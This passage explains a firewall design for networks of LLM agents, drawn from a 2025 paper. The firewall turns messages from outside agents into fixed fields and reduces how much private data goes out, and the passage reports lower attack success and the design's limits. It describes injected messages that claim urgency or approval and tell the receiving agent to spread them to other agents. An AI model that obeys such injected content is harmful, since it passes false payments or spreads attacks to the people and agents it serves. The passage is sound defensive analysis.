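All these screens leave an accepted message in its sender's words. The firewall in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, 2025) instead converts each message from an outside agent into a closed format for the task and checks every field against fixed rules. For the invoice team, the format might have fields for the invoice number, the amount, the due date and the account number. If a message also called the payment urgent, claimed the director's approval and told the receiving agent to alert the others, the firewall would drop those parts and pass on only the four values.

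A second firewall limits what the agent sends out. It reduces private information to the level of detail that the task needs, rather than only allowing or blocking its disclosure. For example, a scheduling agent could say that its user is busy on Tuesday morning without mentioning a medical appointment. Both firewalls run in an environment that outside messages can't reach directly, and they learn their rules for each kind of task from demonstrations.

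The test covered 864 attacks in three domains. With GPT-5, the success rate fell from 84% to 10% for privacy attacks and from 60% to 3% for security attacks. The quality of the agents' work stayed the same or improved.

Fixed fields avoid the main weakness of a deterministic classifier because no field can carry an instruction to repeat itself, however the attacker words it. R therefore falls to zero for that kind of attack at every boundary with such a firewall. A false account number in the correct format would still pass and could spread to every agent that uses it. The receiver has to check the number against the firm's records, which is easier when the number arrives in its own field.

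A fixed message format excludes any information its designer didn't foresee. A supplier's agent might need to warn that an invoice is a duplicate, ask which of two orders a payment covers, or explain why a total has changed. If the format has no field for this, the planner never receives it. The loss would be small for routine invoices or bookings, where the developer knows in advance what the agents need to exchange. It would be much larger in a debate or a joint research project, where the agents contribute mainly through arguments and objections that nobody could list beforehand. Adding a free-text field for comments would let this information through, but it would also let an attacker write to the planner in their own words again.
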